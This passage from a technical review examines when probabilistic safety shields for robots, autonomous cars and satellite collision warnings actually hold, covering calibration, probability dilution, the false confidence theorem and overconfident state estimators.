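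Inference failed in 475 of the 20,000 runs, meaning that the human at some point took an action outside the set the car had inferred. Of those runs, 338 (71%) were unsafe, compared with 100 (about 0.5%) of the other 19,525, so most of the unsafe runs were ones in which inference failed.

A designer could raise the certified level to 98.7% by requiring a starting value of at least 0.7 rather than 0.1, but this would also exclude many starting points at which inference would have worked. Hu instead excludes the starting points at which inference is likely to fail. A classifier trained on a million simulated starting points predicts whether the human's actions will stay inside the inferred set for the whole run. In a test on 200,000 others, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. The starting points that have a high enough value and pass the classifier make up the trusted inference region.

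Hu then repeated the four steps with 20,000 new starting points from that region. This time 107 runs failed, and the certified safety level rose to 99.21%. Inference was wrong in 101 of the failed runs, so wrong inference still accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. The classifier's mistakes do not invalidate the certificate, because the simulations count every failure, including those the classifier did not foresee. A poor classifier would only lower the certified safety level.

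Part of the improvement comes from rejecting difficult cases. When the car meets someone and the starting point is outside the trusted region, it has to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. But for the same certified safety level, Hu's method rejects far fewer starting points than raising the minimum value does.

The car normally makes this check only once, at the start of an encounter. Hu suggests repeating it during longer encounters. But the states a car reaches mid-encounter may not resemble the random starting points, so the 99.21% does not automatically apply to them. If each of 100 independent encounters carried the full 0.79% risk that the certificate allows, the chance of at least one failure would be about 55%.

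### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers one fixed opponent policy. Hu argues that it is still useful because the adversary is trained to cause failures, and a less aggressive human would probably cause no more of them. This expectation is based on experience and is not part of the theorem. In the earlier results, letting the same adversary break the hypothesis raised BeliefSF's failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4% but lowered the other filter's from 22.3% to 8.1%. The effect of an opponent can therefore depend on the filter, and the difference can be much larger than the gain from 97.34% to 99.21%.

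Hu also assumes that filtering the car's actions does not change the distribution of runs. The simulations include the adversary's reactions to the filtered car, so the assumption matters most when the car meets real people, who may react differently. It also matters if the designer adjusts the filter after collecting the data. A more cautious car may encourage pedestrians to step out, which makes the old data unrepresentative. The designer may then need to collect new data and change the filter again, and so on. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, propose methods that repeat this loop, and Binny gives conditions under which it converges.

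### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

BeliefSF can only switch between the types on its list. An older approach includes the possibility that the whole model of the human is wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model in which people usually choose actions that bring them closer to a goal:

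$$P(w \mid x, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta Q(x,w')}}$$

$Q(x,w)$ measures how well action $w$ serves the goal. The model predicts that the person will almost always take the best action when $\beta$ is large, and that every action is equally likely when $\beta = 0$. Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how far the robot should trust its model. The robot keeps a belief over several values of $\beta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step the person takes.

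Suppose a person can either walk straight on or step aside. A high-confidence model gives stepping aside a probability of 0.1, a low-confidence model gives it 0.5, and the robot starts with equal belief in the two models. If the person steps aside, the robot's belief in the low-confidence model rises to 0.83. The predicted probability of another sidestep rises from 0.3 to 0.43, so the robot keeps further away without having to infer why the person stepped aside.

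Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The drone that adjusted its confidence generally kept farther from them than drones with a fixed high or low confidence, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination that the model did not include, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

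The drone's collision probability is supposed to be limited to 1% over a whole planned path, but the planner checks only the most dangerous single moment, so the total can exceed the limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this check is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. They also assume that people do not react to the drone.

Later work extends the method to other predictors and to groups of people. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) widens a neural network's predictions when a driver does something the network had given a low probability. In its example, another car makes an unexpected U-turn, and the adjustment reveals the possible collision 2 seconds earlier, in time to stop. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui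 and colleagues, 2026) runs the predictions 125 times a second on a graphics processor and uses them to steer a real robot among several people.

Bansal and colleagues take a middle course by keeping the list of goals but relying less on the exact probabilities. Their method excludes actions that are very unlikely under the current belief and treats all the others as equally possible. In one test, the model contained two goals and the person walked to a point halfway between them. A standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the path straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. Their method kept that path as a possibility, and the robot avoided the person. The method works as long as the belief correctly separates likely actions from unlikely ones, even if the exact probabilities are wrong.

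## When does a guarantee about the belief hold in the world?

A designer whose shield admits actions with a computed risk of at most $\delta$ wants to conclude that at most a fraction $\delta$ of those actions will fail in the world. Three premises imply this conclusion, though weaker ones are also enough.

### The premises

1. The list of states contains everything that decides whether an action fails.
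2. The prior, the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities match how often things happen in the world.
3. The software computes the belief accurately from these ingredients.

The first premise is false if, for example, the corridor robot can also fall through an open hatch that its model leaves out. The robot's belief assigns probabilities only to "clear" and "blocked", so it doesn't account for the risk of falling.

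The second premise covers the prior as well as the sensor. Suppose the detector is right 95% of the time, as the model assumes, but 90% of the corridors in a building are blocked and the robot's prior is still 0.5. After one "clear" reading, the robot computes a risk of 5%, but about 32% of the corridors with that reading are blocked. A single corridor is either blocked or clear, so a prior of 0.5 can only be right about a group of corridors, here the ones the robot will meet.

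The third premise matters most when the exact belief cannot be computed and must be approximated, for example with a particle filter. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error between a POMDP and an approximation that uses a finite number of particles. Such a bound supports only the third premise, because it assumes the POMDP itself is correct.

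Now let $h$ be the history of actions and observations, $b_h$ the belief computed from it, and $r(b_h,a)$ the total belief in states where action $a$ fails. If the premises hold, $r(b_h,a)$ is also the true probability of failure among all cases with that history. Averaging over the histories in which the shield admits an action gives

$$\Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{admitted}) = \sum_{h,a} \Pr(h,a \mid \text{admitted})\; r(b_h,a) \;\le\; \delta$$

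The inequality holds because the shield allows an action only if $r(b_h,a) \le \delta$, and an average of numbers that are at most $\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The weights in this average can be anything, so the result holds whether the agent is trained, untrained or acting at random.

The guarantee holds in the world only if the agent has no information about the state beyond the history that the shield uses. For example, an agent with a second camera, whose images the shield does not receive, could choose to enter only corridors it sees are blocked. Every entry would then fail, even though the shield's beliefs were correct given its own information.

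The same averaging works for a limit on risk over the rest of the run. $r$ then has to be a correct forecast, which also depends on what the agent will do later.

### Calibration among admitted actions

A guarantee based on a wrong belief can still hold in the world. Suppose that after a "clear" reading, 2% of brightly lit corridors and 8% of dim ones are blocked. The robot's model ignores lighting and computes a 5% risk for both. That risk is wrong for each kind of corridor, but if the two kinds are equally common, it matches the share of corridors the robot enters that are blocked.

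What the argument needs is calibration among admitted actions: of the admitted actions with a stated risk of $p$, a fraction $p$ fail. Writing $q$ for the stated risk, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{admitted}) = \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid \text{admitted}\,] \le \delta$$

Strictly, even this is more than necessary. It is enough that admitted actions fail no more often, on average, than their stated risks imply.

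Unlike a fully correct belief, one that is only calibrated can become miscalibrated when the mix of cases changes. If the robot moves to a building where every corridor is dim, 8% of the corridors it enters will be blocked, but its computed risk will still be 5%. A model that included the lighting would have computed 8% there.

Calibration on average over all proposed actions is not enough. Suppose two contexts are equally common:

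| Context | Stated risk | True risk | Under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5% | admitted |
| B | 5.5% | 1% | blocked |
| Average | 3% | 3% | |

Comparing the two averages would reveal no error. But the shield allows only the actions in context A, which fail 5% of the time, five times the limit, and blocks every action in context B, where the true risk meets the limit.

The shield makes the error worse by selecting actions with a low stated risk, because some of those risks are low only because the model underestimated them. This can happen even when the errors are random. If every action has a true risk of 2% and the model randomly gives it either 0.5% or 3.5%, the average is again correct, but under a 1% limit every admitted action carries twice the permitted risk. An agent that searches for actions the shield will pass can strengthen this effect.

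### How much a small error can matter

Suppose the designer knows that the computed belief $\hat b$ is close to the correct belief $b$, but not exactly how they differ. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any set of states:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat b, b) = \max_{E \subseteq S} \big|\hat b(E) - b(E)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s \in S} \big|\hat b(s) - b(s)\big|$$

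The states in which a given action fails form one such set. If the distance is at most $\eta$, the true probability of that set is at most $\eta$ above the computed one, so an admitted action has a true risk of at most

$$\delta + \eta$$

This bound cannot be improved without further information, because the entire error may be probability that the model should have assigned to failure states but assigned to other states. An error of 0.01 raises a 10% limit to 11%, which a designer may accept, but it raises a limit of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, which is about 100 times the original limit.

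A small risk limit therefore requires an accurate model of the tails of the error distribution. For example, the robot that keeps its estimated position a set number of standard deviations from a wall might use a filter that assumes a bell curve, when 2% of the errors actually come from a curve five times as wide. The total variation distance between the assumed and actual errors is only about 0.013. With a 10% limit, the true risk at the edge of the safe set is 10.6%, but with a 0.1% limit it is 0.63%, more than six times the limit.

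A bound on the ratio is more useful for rare failures. If the correct probability of each state is at most $c$ times the computed one, the true risk is at most $c\delta$, however small $\delta$ is. But this requirement is much stronger. No such $c$ exists in the wall example, because far enough out the wider curve exceeds the assumed one by any factor. No such $c$ exists either if the model gives zero probability to a state that can occur.

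Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman, in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, derive a related bound for robots that plan with a simplified observation model. A neural network that predicts camera images accurately may be too slow for a planner that needs thousands of predictions, so the planner uses a cheaper model. For each state $x$, they measure the gap between the accurate model $p_Z$ and the cheap model $q_Z$ by

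$$\Delta_Z(x) = \int \big|p_Z(z \mid x) - q_Z(z \mid x)\big|\, dz$$

where $z$ is an observation. This is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. Starting from a correct belief at time $t$ and following a fixed policy, the expected rewards at a later time $i$ under the two models differ by at most

$$R^{\max}_i \sum_{l=t+1}^{i} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_Z(x_l)\big]$$

where $R^{\max}_i$ is the largest possible size of the reward at that time. If the reward is a cost of 1 for failure, this becomes a bound on the difference in the probability of failing at time $i$. The errors add up over time. If the gap averages 0.01 per step, the bound after ten steps is 0.1, which is far too loose to support a 1% limit.

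Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compute the gap between the two models in advance at sampled states and reuse those values during planning, so the planner never runs the slow, accurate model. The planner can also use the values to identify routes that pass through places where the faster model is poor. However, the bound assumes that the accurate model is correct. If that model is a network trained on images, the bound does not include its errors.

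### When worse data lower the computed risk

A designer might guard against overconfidence by deliberately widening the belief. This works near a wall, because the required margin grows with the uncertainty. But when the dangerous region is small and the belief is already wide, widening it further moves probability out of that region and lowers the computed risk.

Satellite operators know this problem as probability dilution. When two objects are about to pass each other in orbit, an event called a conjunction, analysts look at the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. A collision occurs if the distance between the objects in that plane is less than their combined radius $R$. Tracking data give a predicted relative position with some standard deviation $S$, taken here to be the same in every direction. The computed collision probability is the share of the bell curve around the prediction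 that lies within the circle of radius $R$. If the prediction is a dead-centre hit, this share is

$$1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}$$

With a combined radius $R$ of 10 metres, a dead-centre prediction gives a collision probability of 39% when the uncertainty $S$ is 10 metres and 0.5% when it is 100 metres. At 710 metres, where $S/R$ is about 71, the probability drops just below 1 in 10,000, the level at which NASA's analysts normally recommend a manoeuvre. For NASA's earlier high-risk level of 4.4 in 10,000, the ratio was about 34. A dead-centre prediction gives the highest probability possible for a given $S$, so once $S/R$ exceeds the ratio for the chosen level, no tracking result can trigger a warning, even if the objects are about to collide.

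Overstating the uncertainty has the same effect. If the real error is 71 metres, a predicted direct hit carries a collision risk of about 1%. If the software assumes an error of 710 metres instead, it computes a risk of about 0.01%, and the operator does nothing.

*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) describes how a typical conjunction develops. Analysts discover it seven to ten days ahead, when the uncertainty is large and the computed probability of collision is low. As new tracking data arrive, the probability rises, peaks when the uncertainty is about 0.7 times the predicted miss distance, and then falls steeply unless the objects are on course to collide. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) mentions asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example.

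### Two different error rates

Dilution alone does not invalidate the argument from the three premises, which limits the share of dismissed conjunctions that end in collision. Critics of the computed probability are mainly concerned with a different quantity, the share of collisions that come from conjunctions the operator dismissed.

A shield can meet its guarantee without ever preventing a failure if the observations behind its belief are useless. Carpenter and colleagues note that the collision circle typically covers about a millionth of the area that operators screen for close approaches (conjunctions). Suppose true positions are spread evenly over that area and the tracking data are useless. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of collision, the operator then dismisses every conjunction. About one in a million ends in a collision, which is well within the limit, but the operator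 foresees none of these collisions.

When the data are weak, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the prior, because the belief stays close to it. If collisions are more common than the prior implies, the data will not correct the error.

An approximate formula shows how the two rates relate. If $S$ is much larger than $R$ and the prediction is a distance $d$ from a dead-centre hit, the computed probability is

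$$\hat p \approx \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\; e^{-d^2/(2S^2)}$$

The second factor is a p-value, the chance that tracking error alone would produce a predicted miss at least this large if the objects were heading for a dead-centre collision. When they are, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a collision probability limit of 1 in 10,000, an operator therefore dismisses about 2% of dead-centre collisions when the uncertainty is 10 times the combined radius, and about half when it is 50 times.

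Carpenter and colleagues checked the first of these cases by simulating 10,000 predictions for objects on a direct collision course. In 2% of them, the computed collision probability was below 1 in 10,000. An operator who took that limit as the rate of missed collisions would underestimate the rate by a factor of 200.

The formula assumes circular errors, which are rare in practice. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues examined 76,225 NASA conjunction records in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* and found that the position variances in the two main directions often differ by several orders of magnitude.

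### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, argue that dilution is one case of a general defect in using probabilities as beliefs. As Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, restate it, their theorem concerns any belief about a continuous quantity whose probability density has a finite maximum. For every true value $\theta$, and every $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

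$$\Pr\nolimits_{X \mid \theta}\big(\mathrm{Bel}_X(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge p$$

Here $X$ is the data and $\mathrm{Bel}_X(A)$ is the probability that the belief assigns to $A$ given those data. In other words, there is always some false claim to which the belief will almost certainly assign a probability close to one.

In the proof, $A$ is everything except a small region around the true value. Since the density is bounded, a small enough region nearly always receives little probability, so $A$ receives nearly all of it.

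The theorem matters when the small region is one that somebody cares about. A robot's belief will nearly always give high probability to the false claim that the robot is more than a micrometre from its actual position, but nobody acts on that claim. For satellites on course to collide, the small region is the collision itself, and the false claim is "no collision".

In other practical cases, Carmichael and Williams found the strongest effects when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one example, they estimated the ratio of two averages whose true values were 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio was 10. With 100 noisy measurements of each, the belief assigned at most 5% probability to the interval from 6 to 14 in more than 80% of simulated datasets.

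Miss distance is also non-linear, since it combines two coordinates through their squares. Errors in either direction add to the squares, so the predicted miss distance tends to exceed the true one. Its square is too large by $2S^2$ on average. The standard calculation then spreads the belief around the prediction, which adds another $2S^2$.

Balch, Martin and Ferson propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position at a chosen confidence level, and manoeuvring if the ellipsoids overlap. Poor tracking makes the ellipsoids larger and warnings more frequent, so there is no dilution. In the two-dimensional version, if the region around the predicted relative position contains the true position 95% of the time, the operator will dismiss at most 5% of real collisions. This limit holds for any prior, but it requires a correct model of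 the tracking errors.

### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the usual Bayesian calculation but argue that using a confidence distribution for the miss distance avoids the problem. This distribution is built so that its statements have the right error rates over repeated datasets, whatever the true distance. For example, if the true distance is exactly $R$, it gives "no collision" more than 95% confidence in only 5% of datasets.

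In the main simulation, the combined radius is 2.00 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites barely collide. As the noise increases, the Bayesian calculation assigns more and more probability to a miss, while the confidence distribution keeps its error rate at about 5%. In one example observation, the measured distance is 5.00 with an uncertainty of 2.50. The confidence distribution assigns 22% confidence to a collision, while the Bayesian calculation assigns it a probability of just under 5%. The Bayesian 90% interval for the distance, from 2.01 to 9.57, excludes the true value.

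Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that the theorem also applies to confidence distributions, which are reliable only for one-sided claims such as "the distance is at most 2". In their simulations with a true distance of 2, the confidence distribution tended to strongly support the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that satellite operators need only the one-sided claim, so the method can work for collision warnings. But an operator with a different question has to derive a new distribution.

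Their solution drops the rule that the degrees of belief in a claim and in its opposite must add to one. Each possible distance gets a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the support for a claim is one minus the highest plausibility of any distance that contradicts it. With poor data, both "collision" and "no collision" can have low support. A shield using this measure could require strong support for "safe" before admitting an action, and it would then block actions when the data are too poor to provide that support.

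### Is the prior to blame?

A Bayesian can answer that the fault lies in the prior, not in the use of probability. The standard collision calculation in effect uses a flat prior, which treats every relative position in an infinite plane as equally likely. Gelman (2019), in *What's wrong with Bayes*, criticises flat priors in a simpler setting. An estimate one standard error above zero is hardly distinguishable from noise, but a flat prior turns it into an 84% probability that the true value is positive.

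Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that an analyst with genuine prior information should use it. He is concerned with the many cases where analysts have none and choose a default prior. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often a trustworthy prior exists. In the forum discussion *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, one participant holds that false confidence is not a problem at all and that ordinary probability is enough for collision avoidance.

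Carpenter and colleagues tried two more realistic priors. The first, which is uniform over the screened region and zero elsewhere, changes the results little, and the difference shrinks as tracking improves, so the infinite plane is not the main source of dilution. The second is a curve fitted to past conjunctions, with an average miss distance of about 5.3 kilometres. They rightly suspect numerical problems with the fit. The curve implies that roughly 4% of conjunctions would pass within 10 metres. That rate is too high, because operators in low Earth orbit see dozens of conjunctions a day, yet Carpenter and colleagues count only one collision, in 2009, as a missed detection.

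A statistical test avoids choosing a prior. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, estimate the miss distance directly and obtain p-values and confidence intervals instead of a collision probability. Carpenter and colleagues compared p-values with the computed probability on 19,317 real encounters, each altered to produce one hit and one miss, and found that p-values gave the better trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms. When the errors are circular, the two measures rank encounters with the same $S$ identically, so any advantage must come from how they compare encounters with different uncertainties.

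### The cost of treating ignorance as danger

NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman reject the overlap test in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, though they accept that dilution is real and that a low collision probability based on poor data is no evidence of safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are. They still recommend that operators treat a diluted low probability like any other and stay on course.

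Hejduk and colleagues assume a miss unless good data indicate a collision, because a manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the mission and can go wrong. They also point out that around 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track. Operators already accept that risk whenever they launch, and Hejduk and colleagues see no reason to treat a poorly tracked object more strictly than an untracked one. A critic could answer that an operator can do something about a poorly tracked object but not about an untracked one.

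The number of manoeuvres is the stronger argument. For about 11,000 past conjunctions involving 12 NASA spacecraft, the overlap test at 95% confidence would have required 6 to 10 times as many manoeuvres in diluted cases as the usual limit, depending on how early the operator had to decide. Hejduk and Snow repeated the comparison with data from 2018 to 2023. The next table gives yearly events per spacecraft, judged half a day before closest approach. The middle column shows the number of cases where the probability was below the limit but would have exceeded it at some smaller uncertainty.

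| Orbit height | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Dilution may have hidden the risk | Overlap at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 0.95 | 1.13 | 75 |
| 350–500 km | 8.06 | 3.88 | 248 |

Operators could probably cope with the cases in the middle column, but not with the number of manoeuvres that the overlap test requires, many of which would achieve little. With a combined radius of 10 metres and an uncertainty of 710 metres, moving 100 metres away from a predicted dead-centre hit lowers the computed probability by only 1%. Halving the probability takes a move of more than 800 metres.

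Hejduk and Snow suggest judging any warning method by the risk that remains over a satellite's lifetime. Suppose a satellite that never manoeuvred would have a 4 in 10,000 chance of colliding with a trackable object. A method that detects 90% of real collisions leaves a risk of 4 in 100,000. This calculation combines the missed-collision rate that concerns the critics with the base rate used in the Bayesian calculation, and an operator can weigh the result against the number of manoeuvres. For the same reason, a shield designer who wants protection against failures, and not only a low failure rate among admitted actions, needs to know what fraction of failing actions the shield would block.

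## How do belief models go wrong, and how much risk does that hide?

Even with a complete list of states, a shield can compute beliefs that are far too confident. The model may understate the noise or count one error as several independent ones, and the software may lose track of the true state. These faults can make an admitted action look safer than it is, but how much risk they hide varies a lot.

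### Understated noise

The simplest fault is a standard deviation that is too small. Take the robot that keeps its estimated position $z$ standard deviations from a wall. If the true standard deviation is $k$ times the stated one, the margin covers only $z/k$ true standard deviations. At the edge of the safe set, the real risk is then

$$1 - \Phi(z/k)$$

| Stated limit | Margin in stated standard deviations | Real risk if the true one is 20% larger | Real risk if it is twice as large |
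|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.004% | 0.9% |

Understating uncertainty causes stricter risk limits to be exceeded by a larger factor. When the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the real risk is 12 times a 1% limit but almost 9,000 times a limit of one in a million. With the same error, keeping the real risk at 1% would require a limit of about 1.6 in a million.

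A Kalman filter that assumes too little sensor noise gives the readings too much weight and overstates how much they reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the robot's position is uncertain by 1 metre, and the filter assumes a sensor error of 1 metre when the real one is 2 metres. The filter gives the reading half the weight and reports a new standard deviation of 0.71 metres. The real standard deviation is 1.12 metres, so the estimate is worse than before the reading. With a 1% limit on risk, the real risk at the edge of the safe set is about 7%.

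The standard filter in the vehicle simulation by Walia and colleagues had this fault, and it led to failure in about 14% of runs. The permitted risk was 0.1%, but this is not directly comparable with the failure rate because it applied to the vehicle's sideways position. The true positions in the published results reach only about 4.4 on either side, inside the limit of 5.

### Errors that share a cause

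Under Bayes' rule, the robot can multiply the evidence from two readings only if their errors are independent given the true state. In the corridor, where the detector is right 95% of the time, each "clear" reading divides the odds of "blocked" by 19. Two "clear" readings take the odds from even to 1 to 361. The robot's belief that the corridor is blocked is then 0.0028, so a shield with a 1% limit lets it enter.

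Now suppose both readings have the same cause. The obstacle might be a sheet of glass that the detector misses every time. If the second reading is right exactly when the first is, it adds no information. The correct belief is still 0.05, which is five times the limit and 18 times the stated risk.

More readings make the error larger. After five "clear" readings, the computed belief is about 1 in 2.5 million, while the correct one is still 1 in 20. Even a partly shared cause can matter. If the second reading repeats the first one time in seven and is otherwise independent, the correct belief after two "clear" readings is already slightly above 1%.

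Averaging position readings creates the same problem. The average of four readings with independent errors has half the standard deviation of a single reading. But if all four contain the same error, perhaps because a beacon is in the wrong place on the map, averaging does not reduce it. If the filter still assumes independent errors, the true standard deviation is twice the one it uses, and its 1% risk limit allows a risk of 12%.

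Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If each of two pedestrians has a 10% chance of being in the robot's way, and the planner treats these chances as independent, it computes a 19% risk of hitting at least one. If the two are walking together, the risk may be only 10%.

### Linearisation in robot mapping

An extended Kalman filter can become overconfident even if its noise levels are right and the errors are independent. Researchers found this in simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), where a robot maps the landmarks around it while estimating its own position on the map. *Affine EKF* (2024) credits Julier and Uhlmann with discovering that the filter's covariance was always too small, whether the robot moved or stood still. Bailey and colleagues later found in simulations that more accurate approximations of the nonlinear models did not fix the overconfidence.

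The cause lies in the map's overall orientation, which the robot cannot measure if it sees only the distances and directions of landmarks relative to itself. Turning the robot and the whole map together leaves every reading unchanged, so the readings should not reduce the uncertainty about that orientation.

But the filter replaces the curved sensor model with a straight-line approximation at the current estimate, which changes after every reading. For comparison, two copies of the equation $x + y = 3$ do not determine $x$. If rounding turns the second copy into $1.01x + y = 3.01$, the pair has the single solution $x = 1$, which comes entirely from the rounding. In the same way, the filter combines slightly different approximations and obtains information about the map's orientation that the readings do not contain.

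*Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) notes that, with noisy readings, the filter's approximations have zero probability of agreeing exactly. A safety margin based on this filter can therefore shrink as the robot gathers data, even though part of the robot's real uncertainty has not changed.

*An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) repairs this fault by defining the estimation error differently, so that every approximation treats a turn or shift of the whole map as unobservable. The paper proves that the resulting filter gains no false information about such turns or shifts. *Affine EKF* lists the fault outside mapping too, in legged robots, projectile tracking, and navigation with a camera and motion sensors.

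### Particle filters that lose the true state

A particle filter regularly redraws its samples, copying those that fit the readings and dropping others. If no samples remain near the true state, the filter gives that state zero probability. Later readings can only reweight existing samples, so the probability stays zero unless random motion or a deliberate injection of new samples puts one near that state.

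Random resampling can remove a real possibility from the belief. Suppose 1,000 samples represent a corridor, and in 50 of them it is blocked. The robot waits and receives no new information, but the filter redraws all 1,000 samples at random at every step. The number of "blocked" samples drifts until it reaches 0 or 1,000, which takes about 400 steps on average. In 95% of cases it reaches 0, and the shield then computes zero risk, although one such corridor in 20 is blocked. Engineers can slow this drift by redrawing less often or by using a less random method.

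A barrier that computes risk from the particles has the same problem. Han and colleagues limit the total weight of the particles in the danger area, which represents the expected number of objects there. For a 5% risk limit, this total must stay below $\ln(1/0.95)$, or about 0.051. An object whose particles have all disappeared adds nothing to the total, so the barrier condition is the same as if the object were absent.

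*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) varied the number of particles in POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures from sampled states. A simulated robot had to decide which of 11 rocks were worth collecting, which gives 2,048 combinations of good and bad rocks. A rule required at least 80% confidence that a rock was good. With 32,768 particles, the robot never broke the rule. With 16,384 it broke the rule 15 times in 100 runs, and with 2,048, an average of one particle per combination, 237 times. The number of particles also set the number of simulated futures, so some of these mistakes may have come from poor planning rather than poor beliefs.

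### Learned perception in new conditions

When a neural network supplies the observations, the designer usually measures its error rates on labelled images. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways conditions can change afterwards. A new control policy takes the agent to different states but does not change the network's error rates in each state, so a belief that uses those rates remains valid. New surroundings can change the rates themselves, which Scarbro and Mangal call deployment shift, and a belief that uses the measured rates is then wrong.

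Repeated readings magnify this error. If dim light lowers the corridor detector's accuracy from 95% to 80%, the correct belief in "blocked" after one "clear" reading is 0.2, four times what the shield computes. After two, it is 0.059, 21 times what the shield computes. The second reading reduces the real risk, but by a much smaller factor than the shield computes. If the dim light also makes the detector repeat its mistakes, the correct belief may stay at 0.2.

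Scarbro and Mangal tested a shield of this kind on a simulated version of the taxiing aircraft. The shield computed one belief from the estimated error rates, while the simulated camera made errors at different rates that were still within the statistical uncertainty of the data. At the setting with the fewest failures, the aircraft left its permitted limits in 35.5% of 200 runs and got stuck in another 15.5%.

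These failures do not show that a stated limit was wrong. The strictest setting in the test required each action to be safe with a probability of at least 95%, which allows a failure rate of up to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, over a 20-step run. The errors in the rates may not have been the main cause of the failures. When the researchers searched for the rates that would cause the most failures, the failure rate rose only to 37.5%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

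### Breaking the planner and breaking the belief

A shield over beliefs can correct a faulty planner if the belief itself is sound. In *Rule-based Shield Synthesis for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli tested this with a robot that earns more reward for moving fast but may collide in cluttered parts of its route. They deliberately lowered the parameter that controls how much the planner explores. If this value is too low, the planner can conclude too early that it has found the best action.

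With the correct value of 103, none of 100 unshielded runs failed. With values of 90, 70 and 50, 1, 9 and 31 runs failed. The shield allowed fast movement only when the belief in a clear path was high enough, or the belief in a heavily cluttered one low enough, to keep the computed collision risk below 5%. At a value of 70, it raised the average reward from 4.9 to 9.0. At 50, the average rose from 0.7 to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. The shielded results are reported as rewards, not collision counts.

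In the tiger problem, the faulty planner made the wrong choice about 24% of the time, and the shield restored the average reward to exactly that of the correct planner. This worked because the planner's fault did not affect the belief. If the belief is wrong, the planner and the shield share the error, and the shield can allow actions it should block.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, made a simulated robot's planner overconfident or underconfident about the robot's position and about pedestrians' future positions. For example, they made the pedestrian predictions overconfident by cutting the initial variance to a hundredth of its usual value. The robot had to travel 36 metres along a corridor among the pedestrians. Twenty times a second, its planner compared 400 possible paths for the next two seconds,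 with a 5% limit on the collision probability at each moment.

The next table gives the results for the most crowded scene. The stated risk is the planner's average collision probability for the next moment. The collision figures cover only runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Pedestrian predictions | Robot's position | Stated risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
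| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

When both beliefs were overconfident, collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as the planner predicted. The collision rate was still just under the 5% limit, so a designer who checked only the limit would have missed the error. The predicted risk varied by a factor of about 40 between settings, while the collision rate hardly changed.

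The planner understated the risk even when both beliefs were underconfident, so overconfidence does not explain the whole gap. One likely reason is that the planner's formula uses too small a collision area. The test counts a collision when the centres of the robot and a pedestrian are less than 0.8 metres apart, but the formula uses a square that extends only 0.4 metres to each side. A person standing 0.6 metres straight ahead would count as a collision but add almost nothing to the stated risk if the planner were sure of both positions. Serfling and colleagues nevertheless describe the square as conservative. The paper also gives the limit in the rule for rejecting paths as 0.95 instead of 0.05. If the program used the printed limit, the rule would almost never have rejected a path.

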